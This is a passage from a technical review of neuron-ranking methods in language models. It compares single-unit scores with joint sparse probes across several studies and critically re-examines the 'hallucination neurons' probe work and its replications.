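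Close copies are thus rare in Llama-2-7B, but a neuron can be redundant in a joint probe without them. If 20 units each correlate at 0.2 with a given unit and not at all with each other, together they predict 20 × 0.04 = 80 per cent of its variance. That is as much as B and C predict of A, but none of these correlations would be included in a count of strongly correlated pairs.

Neurons can also replace each other in the network's own computation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six feed-forward neurons, each in a different layer, that support the use of "an" before a vowel. The experiment ablated the other neurons in those layers, apart from some that are always active, and tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. Removing any one of the six left the predictions almost as close to the intact model's as keeping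 all six did. Others could replace even the neuron that worked best by itself. The study finds that redundancy varies between such groups, and six neurons for one narrow behaviour are too few to generalise from.

### The layers that pooled probes select

When researchers pool all layers into one probe, they often count how many of the selected units come from each layer. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad did this for three models, using an elastic-net probe on all 9,984 units. They selected the smallest share of top-ranked units that came within one percentage point of the accuracy of the probe on all units. This share was 5 per cent for parts of speech and 15 per cent for a more complex syntactic task. The units selected for word endings were mostly in the first two layers, while those for complex syntax were mostly in higher layers. BERT's selected units were spread more evenly across layers than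 XLNet's.

This order agrees with earlier studies that probed each layer separately, so the layer counts probably reflect real differences between layers. But many unselected units also carry the information. The table shows the part-of-speech accuracy (%) of new probes that Durrani and colleagues trained on different sets of units.

| Units in the new probe | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
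| All 9,984 | 96.16 | 96.19 | 96.72 |
| Top 5 per cent | 95.92 | 96.49 | 96.48 |
| Random 5 per cent | 94.12 | 95.19 | 94.38 |
| Bottom 5 per cent | 93.20 | 91.20 | 93.21 |

Random units from anywhere in the model do almost as well as the top ones. The differences look small partly because the task is easy, since giving each word its most frequent tag already works well. Still, Dalvi and colleagues' finding that 85 per cent of BERT's units were dispensable is weak evidence of whether the correlation groups were well chosen, because random subsets do so well.

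*A Few Bad Neurons* found that the weights for layer 20 changed little when it varied the other layers in the probe. The study fitted its probes to features from a sparse autoencoder rather than to the units themselves, then translated the weights back to the units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features may overlap less than the units do. Across all of layer 20, the average variance of the weights between probes was 0.00004, but this figure is hard to judge because most of the weights are close to zero.

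Brief training could also explain the stability. If a logistic probe starts with all coefficients at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step of gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to that input's covariance with the label. The other inputs affect that coefficient only in later steps. *A Few Bad Neurons* describes an initial probe trained for one pass through the data, and weights from such a short run could still resemble single-unit scores.

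The study's layer selection is also unclear. It describes a search over the last 30 per cent of the layers, but the final list for the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B includes layers 5 to 8. It also reports the accuracy of the comparison probe on raw activations as 100 per cent in one place and about 60 per cent in another. Its results are therefore weak evidence that coefficients generally remain stable when the layers change.

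Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether selected units show where a property is represented, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained probes on the hidden state at the last token. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, single-layer probes generally worked best in the middle of the network, such as at layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They then pooled the units from all layers and tightened an L1 penalty until only 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of them had non-zero coefficients. These selected units came from many layers, with a high concentration in the last one.

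The single-layer probes show that these models do not represent grammaticality mainly in the last layer, although the pooled probe alone might suggest that they do. Wang and colleagues found further evidence of this by training probes on random units from all layers. These probes also worked reasonably well, although they fell further behind probes trained on the selected units as the sets got smaller.

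The concentration in the last layer could result from how L1 treats near-copies. Suppose each of 20 middle layers has near-copies of the same five informative units, and the last layer has five informative units with no close copies elsewhere. An L1 probe needs only one copy of each signal, so it might select five units scattered over the middle layers and five in the last layer. The last layer would then have 20 times as many selected units as the average middle layer, although each layer holds five signals.

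Activation scale may also contribute. Wang and colleagues describe standardising the units for their single-layer probes but not for the pooled L1 probe. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, and without standardisation an L1 penalty is weaker for units with larger activations. In the example with updates of variance 0.1, a unit's standard deviation doubles over about 30 layers, which halves the effective penalty. A pooled probe on standardised units would show how much of the concentration comes from scale.

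It is safer to infer which layer holds the information from the selected units' location when the units left out lack that information. Durrani and colleagues found signs of this in XLNet after training it further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The units selected for linguistic tasks shifted towards lower layers, and a new part-of-speech probe on the lowest-ranked 5 per cent of units scored only 35 per cent, down from 91 per cent. In BERT, such a probe still scored 93 per cent after the same training, so even the lowest-ranked units carried most of the information.

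## Single-unit and joint rankings compared in language models

If even the units that a joint probe ranks lowest carry most of the information about a property, a score that rates each unit separately might put some of them near the top. Four studies have ranked the same units with both single-unit scores and joint probes. Their evidence on how coefficients change is indirect, because their main experiments compare rankings within one layer and do not follow a unit's coefficient from a single-unit probe to a layer probe and then to a whole-model probe. Three of the studies date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest model in any of the four has 6.9 billion parameters.

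### Three rankings of the same 768 units

Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 hidden-state dimensions of a multilingual BERT layer in three ways, including Probeless and a linear ranking. Probeless scores each unit by the difference between its class means. If a property has more than two values, Probeless sums the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The linear ranking sorts units by their absolute weights in an elastic-net probe trained on the whole layer.

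The Gaussian ranking, which Torroba Hennigen and others devised in 2020, first picks the unit that best predicts the property alone, then the unit that most improves the prediction when added to the first, and so on. To make these predictions, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations for each value of the property. The distribution for any smaller set of units follows directly from the full one, so the researcher can test many sets without training a new probe for each.

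The Gaussian ranking therefore begins as a single-unit score and takes more of the other units into account at each step. In the least-squares example, unit C alone explains 36 per cent of the label's variance, while A and B alone explain 25 per cent each, so a step-by-step search takes C first. Adding B raises the figure to 39 per cent, but adding A leaves it at 36, so B comes second and A last, although the two tie when scored separately.

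Antverg and Belinkov applied the three rankings to 52 pairs of a language and a grammatical attribute, such as tense in English or gender in Spanish, at layers 2, 7 and 12, for a total of 156 cases. Two random lists of 100 units out of 768 would share 13 on average, and three would share 1.7. The top 100 units of the three rankings had more than 1.7 in common in every case, which is only weak evidence of agreement. In most cases the largest overlap was between Probeless and the linear ranking, so the linear ranking agreed more with a single-unit score than with the other method that considers several units at once.

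Probeless also gave the most consistent lists across languages. Its top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. The Gaussian ranking was rarely this consistent, which Antverg and Belinkov see as a possible weakness. But redundancy among units could also explain the inconsistency. If five units carry the same information, a method that rewards only new information selects only one, and small differences between the Spanish and French data can decide which. Probeless gives all five similar scores and lists them all in both languages.

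### Good probes with bad rankings

Researchers often test a ranking by training a probe on its top k units and measuring accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking. To separate the two effects, they combined a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with seven rankings: the three above, the same three in reverse order, and a random one.

In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random order and every reversed ranking fell below it. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian probe was sometimes more accurate with random or even reversed units than the linear probe was with its own top units, and sometimes the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. The Gaussian probe's accuracy could also drop below that of always guessing the most common value.

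Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by giving each word a random label and training the probes to predict it, which a probe can only do by learning each word's label. Beyond a certain number of units, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random labels was always smaller for the Gaussian probe. It did especially well on parts of speech, where many examples are pronouns, determiners and other words from short, fixed lists. It failed on attributes for which few or none of the informative units had normally distributed activations.

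A fair comparison of a single-unit ranking with a joint one must use the same probe for both. If two papers report different accuracies for their top 50 units but used different probes, the difference is weak evidence about which set of units is better.

### Small sets and large sets

For small sets of units, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. As the sets grew, its own ranking became the better of the two. Probeless did reasonably well but was usually worse than both.

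A joint weight describes a unit's contribution when all the other units are present, so the units with the largest weights need not form the best small set. The earlier example layer had four identical copies of a unit that correlates at 0.6 with the label, plus a fifth unit that correlates at 0.3 with the label and not at all with the copies. Under an L2 penalty of 0.5, each copy had a weight of 0.13 and the fifth unit had a weight of 0.20. The table gives the percentage of variance that a new unpenalised probe explains using only the top units of each ranking.

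| Units kept | Single-unit ranking | Joint L2 ranking | Step-by-step ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The joint ranking puts the worst possible unit first, because the four copies split the weight among them. The single-unit ranking starts well but then adds three copies that contribute nothing. The step-by-step ranking avoids both problems here, but it can miss two units that are useful only together.

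Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why the Gaussian ranking lost its lead in larger sets. The search examines every possible set only when choosing the first unit, and it skips more combinations with each unit it adds. It also tends to miss informative units whose activations are far from normally distributed, because adding them does not help the Gaussian probe. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large layers.

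### Changing the ranked units inside the model

Antverg and Belinkov next changed the top-ranked units and observed the model's word predictions. Ablation, which set the units to zero, showed little difference between the rankings. In most cases they could ablate about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. In some cases a reversed ranking gave better results than the original. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or, after losing 600 to 700 units, meaningless punctuation.

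They had more success shifting the activations towards another value of the attribute. To change present tense to past, for example, they subtracted each selected unit's mean activation on present verbs from its mean on past verbs, and added a multiple of the difference to the unit's activation. The multiple was 8 for the top-ranked unit and fell to zero for the lowest. They counted a prediction as a success if the model produced a different form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate in per cent at the point where it levelled off, with the number of shifted units in brackets.

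| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39 (60) | 26 (150) | 38 (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37 (50) | 34 (70) | 34 (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28 (110) | 19 (100) | 35 (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26 (50) | 20 (40) | 25 (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29 (50) | 25 (80) | 37 (50) |
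| Spanish gender, 7 | 29 (50) | 31 (50) | 33 (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |

Probeless had the highest success rate in five of these nine cases and the linear ranking in four. Probeless needed the fewest units in eight cases and tied with the linear ranking in the ninth. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends more than the two probe-based rankings to select units that the model uses.

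But this experiment favours Probeless by design. It shifts each unit in proportion to its mean difference, which is what Probeless ranks by, so for any given number of units, Probeless picks those with the largest basic shift. A unit with a large joint weight and a small mean difference barely moves, and a pure suppressor doesn't move, even if the model relies on it. Larger shifts would also explain why Probeless caused more errors of other kinds. A stricter test would change the activations by the same total amount under each ranking. Probeless's advantage also depended on the model, since in XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking and Probeless shared the lead.

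This objection applies less to the comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings, because neither ranks units by their mean differences. The linear ranking had the higher success rate in eight of the nine cases, although the Gaussian ranking had selected better small sets of units for probing.

### Agreement among six methods

Fan and colleagues compared six rankings in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Two rate each unit separately: Probeless and the score based on how much high activations overlap with the property. Three use the weights of joint probes with L1, L2 or elastic-net penalties, and the sixth is the Gaussian ranking. Each task was to separate words with a given tag, such as a part of speech, from an equal number of other words.

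Since nobody knows the correct ranking, Fan and colleagues measured agreement between methods. They merged all the methods' rankings into one list, giving more weight to units near the top of a ranking, and compared each method's top 10, 30 and 50 units with the merged list. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The table gives the average scores for parts of speech in the middle and last layers.

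| Ranking | BERT, 6 | BERT, 12 | RoBERTa, 6 | RoBERTa, 12 | XLM-R, 6 | XLM-R, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| L1 | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| L2 | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
| Activation overlap | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.344 |
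| Gaussian | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.153 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share over 60 per cent of their top units, but only the closest pairs overlap that much. In BERT, Probeless shared up to 66 per cent of its top units with the elastic net and 55 per cent with L1. It shared at most 30 per cent with the activation-overlap score, even though both rate units separately. Whether a score is single-unit or joint is therefore not enough to predict which other scores it will resemble.

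The mathematics of the L1 penalty partly explains this. A very strong L1 penalty keeps every coefficient at zero. If the classes are balanced, the first unit to get a non-zero coefficient as the penalty weakens is the one with the largest difference between class means, which Probeless also ranks first. The same is true of the elastic net. Overlap between units affects the choice only from the second unit on.

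An L2 probe's ranking also approaches the ranking by mean differences, but only when the penalty is strong. Fan and colleagues used the same λ for every penalty, and in Dalvi and colleagues' grid search, a given λ lowered accuracy far more with L1 than with L2. The L2 ranking's low agreement may therefore have more to do with the strength of the penalty than with its type.

In the last layer, agreement fell sharply for the elastic net and L1 in all three models, and L2 moved ahead of both in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Agreement fell less for Probeless. Fan and colleagues suggest that the units in these last layers are highly correlated, because L2 keeps groups of similar units while L1 picks out a few. They call this a hypothesis when they discuss the scores, but their conclusion treats it as an established reason why last layers are hard to interpret. Correlation would produce this pattern, but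 so could other features of the last layer, such as differences in activation scale if the probes used unstandardised activations.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of correctness because a group of similar methods could dominate the vote, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, a joint probe that correctly gives a suppressor a large weight agrees less with every single-unit method, because those methods can't detect suppressors.

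The L2 ranking agreed only moderately with the others but gave the most accurate probes. When Fan and colleagues trained new probes on the top 30 BERT units from each ranking, accuracy was 95 per cent for L2, 93 for L1, 92 for Probeless, 91 for activation overlap and 81 for random units. This fits the idea that units with the highest single-unit scores often carry overlapping information. However, Fan and colleagues point out that testing with a linear classifier tends to favour rankings that come from linear classifiers.

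### Neurons that identify a phrase only together

Gurnee and colleagues searched for small sets of feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 properties and limited each probe to k neurons from one layer.

For larger values of k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest coefficients, retrained on those alone, and repeated. A neuron whose weight was low because it shared information with others can therefore gain weight once those others are removed. However, to save computing time, they first discarded neurons with small differences between class means, which would remove a pure suppressor before any joint probe could give it a weight.

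In one test, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to phrases with only one of the two words, such as "social media". Many single neurons separated compound phrases from such alternatives almost perfectly. In ordinary text, however, the same neurons also responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the target. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons from one layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

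In an invented example, three neurons each have an activation of 1 on the target phrase. On other text, each has an activation of 2 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, and no two are active on the same example. Their sum is always 3 on the target and at most 2 elsewhere, so a cut-off of 2.5 makes no mistakes. With equal numbers of target and other examples, each neuron alone has a standardised least-squares coefficient of 0.29 and explains 9 per cent of the variance. In a probe with all three, each coefficient rises to 0.75 because the neurons respond to different non-target text, and together they explain 67 per cent of the variance.

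The single-unit score also depends on which examples the researcher compares with the target. One neuron may look sufficient when those examples are phrases that share a word with the target, but it looks weak when the comparison is with all text.

If one neuron predicts a property poorly and several predict it well, the network may be representing the property with neurons that each also respond to other things, as for "social security". The property may also be made up of simpler ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, which a probe for athletes could combine. They suggest checking which neurons are active on the same examples. If only one sport neuron responds to each athlete, "athlete" is probably a union of separate categories. The check doesn't help with a property such as "living female footballer", because neurons for being alive, being female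 and playing football would be active together.

Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data. They recommend removing the neurons already found and searching again until no informative ones remain. For the compound phrases, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well individually, and a probe limited to five neurons would miss them. The method also can't detect properties that the model builds up over several layers, because every probe uses a single layer.

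Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to study single neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the average prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000. A single neuron can thus identify French very well and still have little effect when removed. Other neurons may carry the same information in the larger model, though the ablation does not show which ones. Ablating single neurons linked to facts about people, such as their occupation, also had very little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier or that other neurons made up for the loss.

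### Rankings when concepts are correlated

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using concepts that were correlated in the training data. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made some combinations more common, such as science with positive sentiment. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so units that only indicated positive sentiment did not help a probe identify science.

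In one experiment, k units were selected either by the difference between class means or by their weights in an L1-regularised probe trained on all units, and a new logistic probe was then trained on the selected units. Each selection method was scored by the correlation between the new probe's output and the correct labels, averaged over the concepts. Selection by L1 weights scored higher for small k, but selection by mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10.

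This is consistent with Antverg and Belinkov's results. In their small sets, the joint weights did worse than the step-by-step Gaussian search, but Probeless, which ranks units by mean differences, usually did worse than both. An L1 penalty should suit small sets especially well, because it tends to pick one of several similar units. In the example with four copies and a weaker unit, tiny differences between the copies would typically lead an L1 probe to choose one copy first and the weaker unit second, as the step-by-step search does.

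The advantage could disappear in larger sets because the L1 probe gives all remaining units a weight of zero, so it no longer ranks them. The mean difference still ranks every unit, and several noisy copies of a signal can together predict the label better than one. Mueller and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Joint weights only partly correct for correlated concepts. Suppose unit T correlates at 0.6 with science, unit P correlates at 0.6 with positive sentiment, and the two concepts correlate at 0.9 in the training data. If P is related to science only through sentiment, its correlation with the science label is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so P looks 90 per cent as important as T when the units are scored separately. In a joint least-squares probe, the coefficients are 0.47 for T and 0.39 for P, so P still looks 81 per cent as important, although it is useless on the test sentences. P keeps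 so much weight because T is a noisy measure of science and, in the training data, sentiment provides some of the information about science that T lacks.

The crossing point between 5 and 10 units may not hold for other models. Mueller and colleagues found it in Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the series, using artificial sentences with four concepts. They describe the selected inputs as neurons but also mention training sparse probes on sparse autoencoder features, which may overlap less than neurons do.

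## Hallucination neurons: a whole-model probe re-examined

Most of the comparisons so far ranked units within single layers. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues instead fitted one joint probe to all the feed-forward neurons of a model. Based on the probe's weights, they reported that a subset of fewer than one in a thousand neurons can be used to predict whether a language model will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They called these H-Neurons. Others have since tried similar experiments. In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues tested whether the method picks out the same neurons when the data or the penalty changes.

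### How the probe selects neurons

Gao and colleagues begin with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The model answers each question ten times. The researchers keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marks the words that contain the answer itself, such as a name.

The score for each neuron is the size of its contribution as a share of its layer's whole output, the measure that Chen and colleagues later used for invented references. Averaging the scores over the answer tokens gives one row of data per response, and averaging over the remaining tokens gives a second. The label is 1 only for the answer tokens of false answers. (The printed formula swaps true and false answers, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

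A logistic probe with an L1 penalty takes the scores of all neurons as inputs, and the neurons with positive weights become the H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty that maximises the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA while the selected neurons are suppressed. The second term is higher when the model can lose the selected neurons without harm, so it partly determines how many neurons are selected.

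The table compares the accuracy (%) of the resulting probes with that of probes on the same number of random neurons, for two of the six models. All the probes were trained only on TriviaQA. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and the last column uses questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
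| Gemma 3 4B | Random | 62.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Selected | 76.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 56.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selected | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 |

The reported shares correspond to about 35 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons and about 9 of Llama's 458,752. On the three ordinary question sets, the selected neurons beat the random ones by 10 to 15 points. Llama's selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about non-existent things, although Gao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

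Nine random neurons out of 458,752 are also a weak baseline. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons from all layers of three models by a weighted difference between class means, measured at the last token of the prompt. It found that larger random sets were competitive with selected ones, and that selection helped mainly in very small sets.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found the same pattern on medical questions. They ranked the neurons of one layer by AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one (0.5 is chance level). The top-ranked neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference disappeared by about 300 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on 500 random neurons reached 0.859, compared with 0.815 for all 14,336 neurons of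 the layer.

Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates, so this result may be weaker evidence than it looks that many neurons carry the hallucination signal. Meditron-7B, one of their medical models, got 74 per cent of the questions wrong in one dataset and 5 per cent in another. Based on their published counts, a classifier given only the dataset each question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron, whose best probe reached 0.80. A few hundred random neurons may be enough to identify the dataset. For Llama the same calculation gives 0.67, so its probe must have learned considerably more than which dataset each question came from.

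### Two readings of the weights

Gao and colleagues interpret each weight as the neuron's "marginal contribution" to the log-odds of hallucination, but the probe's weights are fitted jointly, so each one depends on all the other neurons in the probe. A neuron that predicts hallucination well on its own can therefore have a weight of zero.

The weight also doesn't give the effect of changing the neuron inside the model. Such a change also alters the scores of neurons in later layers, so the total change in the probe's log-odds is roughly

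w_j × (change in score j) + Σ_k w_k × (resulting change in score k),

and the weight w_j describes only the first term. Even this total describes the probe's prediction and not the model's tendency to hallucinate.

The second reading is that a positive weight means the neuron's activation correlates positively with hallucination. Gao and colleagues use this to justify their choice of neurons for intervention, and Chen and colleagues read positive weights in the same way. But a joint coefficient can have the opposite sign to the neuron's own correlation with the label, as happened with unit A. The rule could therefore keep a neuron that is less active in false answers and drop one that is more active in them.

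The label in this probe also isn't simply hallucination, as two hypothetical neurons, P and Q, illustrate. P scores 1 on the answer tokens of every response, true or false, and 0 on all other tokens. Q scores 1 on all tokens of false responses and 0 on all tokens of true ones.

| Row | Number of rows | P | Q | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False response, answer tokens | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False response, other tokens | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
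| True response, answer tokens | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True response, other tokens | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are uncorrelated, and each correlates at 0.58 with the label. A joint probe gives them equal positive weights because the label is 1 only when both are active. P would count as an H-Neuron although it is equally active in true and false answers. To exclude such neurons, Gao and colleagues included the answer tokens of true responses among the negative examples. That works if some neuron is active only on false answers, since the L1 penalty would be smaller for that neuron than for the pair, but it fails if the probe has to combine P with Q.

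The score also ignores the sign of the activation. A neuron at −3 gets the same score as one at +3, so a positive weight is at most evidence of a link between hallucination and the size of a neuron's contribution.

With a strong L1 penalty and only a few selected neurons, most weights probably have the same sign as the single-neuron correlations, because this is always true of the first neuron to enter such a probe. Comparing each selected neuron's mean score on true and false answers would be an easy way to check this.

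### Prediction holds up better than the list of neurons

Cavus and colleagues repeated the method, with several changes, on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They labelled a question as hallucinated if none of ten responses contained the reference answer, fixed the penalty at C = 1.0, trained a separate probe for each dataset, and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight.

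| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: neurons selected | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma: AUROC | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma: neurons selected | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| MedGemma: AUROC | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.612 |

A few neurons thus predict the labels well on two datasets and poorly on the third. Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare different quantities. Their gap is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gaps they cite are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, is closer to the original measure. For Gemma it was 71 per cent on TriviaQA, below the 77 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

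The labels differ too. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as an incorrect response, so a question that the model declines ten times is labelled "hallucinated". Gao and colleagues excluded such questions. Some of the selected neurons may therefore detect refusals, which could have raised the AUROC on any dataset with many refusals.

The number of neurons depends heavily on the L1 penalty. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a blog post about another replication on Gemma 3 4B, Nguyen reports 38 neurons with an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, close to the original result. Cavus and colleagues found 9 on the same model and question set. Nguyen also found that the neuron with the largest weight disappeared from the probe when the penalty was weaker.

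A weaker penalty usually lets more neurons into the probe, but it can also shrink the weight of a neuron selected under a stronger one, as the earlier example of an irrelevant unit shows. In that example, units 1 and 2 determine the label, and unit 3 correlates at 0.6 with both. At λ₁ = 0.35, the probe contains only unit 3, with a weight of 0.25. At λ₁ = 0.1, units 1 and 2 have weights of 0.36 each and unit 3 has only 0.07, and its weight approaches zero as the penalty does. Unit 3 comes first under the strong penalty because it correlates with both of the other units, and it loses its weight once they enter the probe.

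Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on the selected neurons within each dataset for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a second run, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Neurons also at the top of an L2 ranking | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

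For 19 of the 22 selected neurons, at least one neuron outside the set has a closely correlated score. Part of this correlation may arise because all scores in a layer are divided by the length of the same output vector, so they rise and fall together when that length changes. If two neurons' own contributions are unrelated and vary by the same small percentage as the length does, their scores correlate at about 0.5.

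A correlation of 0.7 also doesn't make two neurons interchangeable. If a selected neuron correlates with the label at 0.5, its relative could correlate with the label at anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. To show that a relative can replace a selected neuron, a researcher would have to swap the two and refit the probe.

The overlap between resamples is more direct evidence. Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on five bootstrap resamples, data sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original examples. For each pair of resamples, they divided the number of neurons selected in both by the number selected in either. An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share six or seven neurons. That is below their threshold of 0.7, but two random lists of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. Some neurons are clearly selected more consistently than others, but about a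 third of the list depends on which examples were drawn.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained such probes with different random seeds and found nearly the same average overlap, 0.467. They took this as confirmation that the selected neurons reflect a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues took similar values as a sign that the selection isn't unique. Both can be right, since probes can repeatedly detect a real signal through partly different neurons.

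Chen and colleagues tried to make the list more reliable by fitting an elastic-net probe to 20 random halves of the data and keeping only neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of the fits. This left between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors, and none when the labels were shuffled. The procedure removes neurons that were selected only by chance in one sample. It can also remove informative neurons, because if three are near-copies and each is selected in a third of the fits, none passes the threshold.

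The agreement with the L2 ranking is low, from 0 to 25 per cent, but this is weaker evidence about the neurons because L2 spreads the weight across similar neurons, while L1 selects a few.

### Different neurons for different questions

The lists also changed with the dataset. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The most notable recurrence was neuron 4146 in layer 16, which was on the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists in Gemma and the BioASQ list in MedGemma.

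A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets' neuron lists did not overlap. Across all six pairings of different training and test datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.626 to 0.868. The datasets therefore share at least some of the information that predicts wrong answers, and an L1 probe can reach it through different neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same field and 0.563 when they came from different fields. They conclude that each field has its own hallucination neurons. But their six fields include judging the sentiment of financial news, the morality of actions and the security of code, and they count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

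If a task has only two or three possible answers and the model errs more often when it gives one of them, a probe can predict errors by detecting which answer the model gave. Such a probe would fail on another task and could even be systematically wrong. This might explain why one probe trained on code scored only 0.210 on moral judgements. The three datasets used by Cavus and colleagues all ask for facts, so their transfer results are more relevant to hallucination in the usual sense.

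### What happens when researchers suppress the neurons

Neurons can predict hallucination without causing it, so Gao and colleagues tested for a causal effect by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this behaviour over-compliance and regard hallucination as one form of it.

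Cavus and colleagues instead measured accuracy, using 500 held-out questions per condition and five random seeds. They compared the selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

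The paper concludes that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect beyond that of intervening on random neurons. But its significance test (McNemar's test, which compares right and wrong answers to the same questions) compares suppression only with the unchanged model. On TriviaQA, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4 points lost with the selected neurons. The remaining one-point difference is five answers in 500, and the paper reports no test of whether it exceeds chance. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as with the selected neurons, but in the opposite direction.

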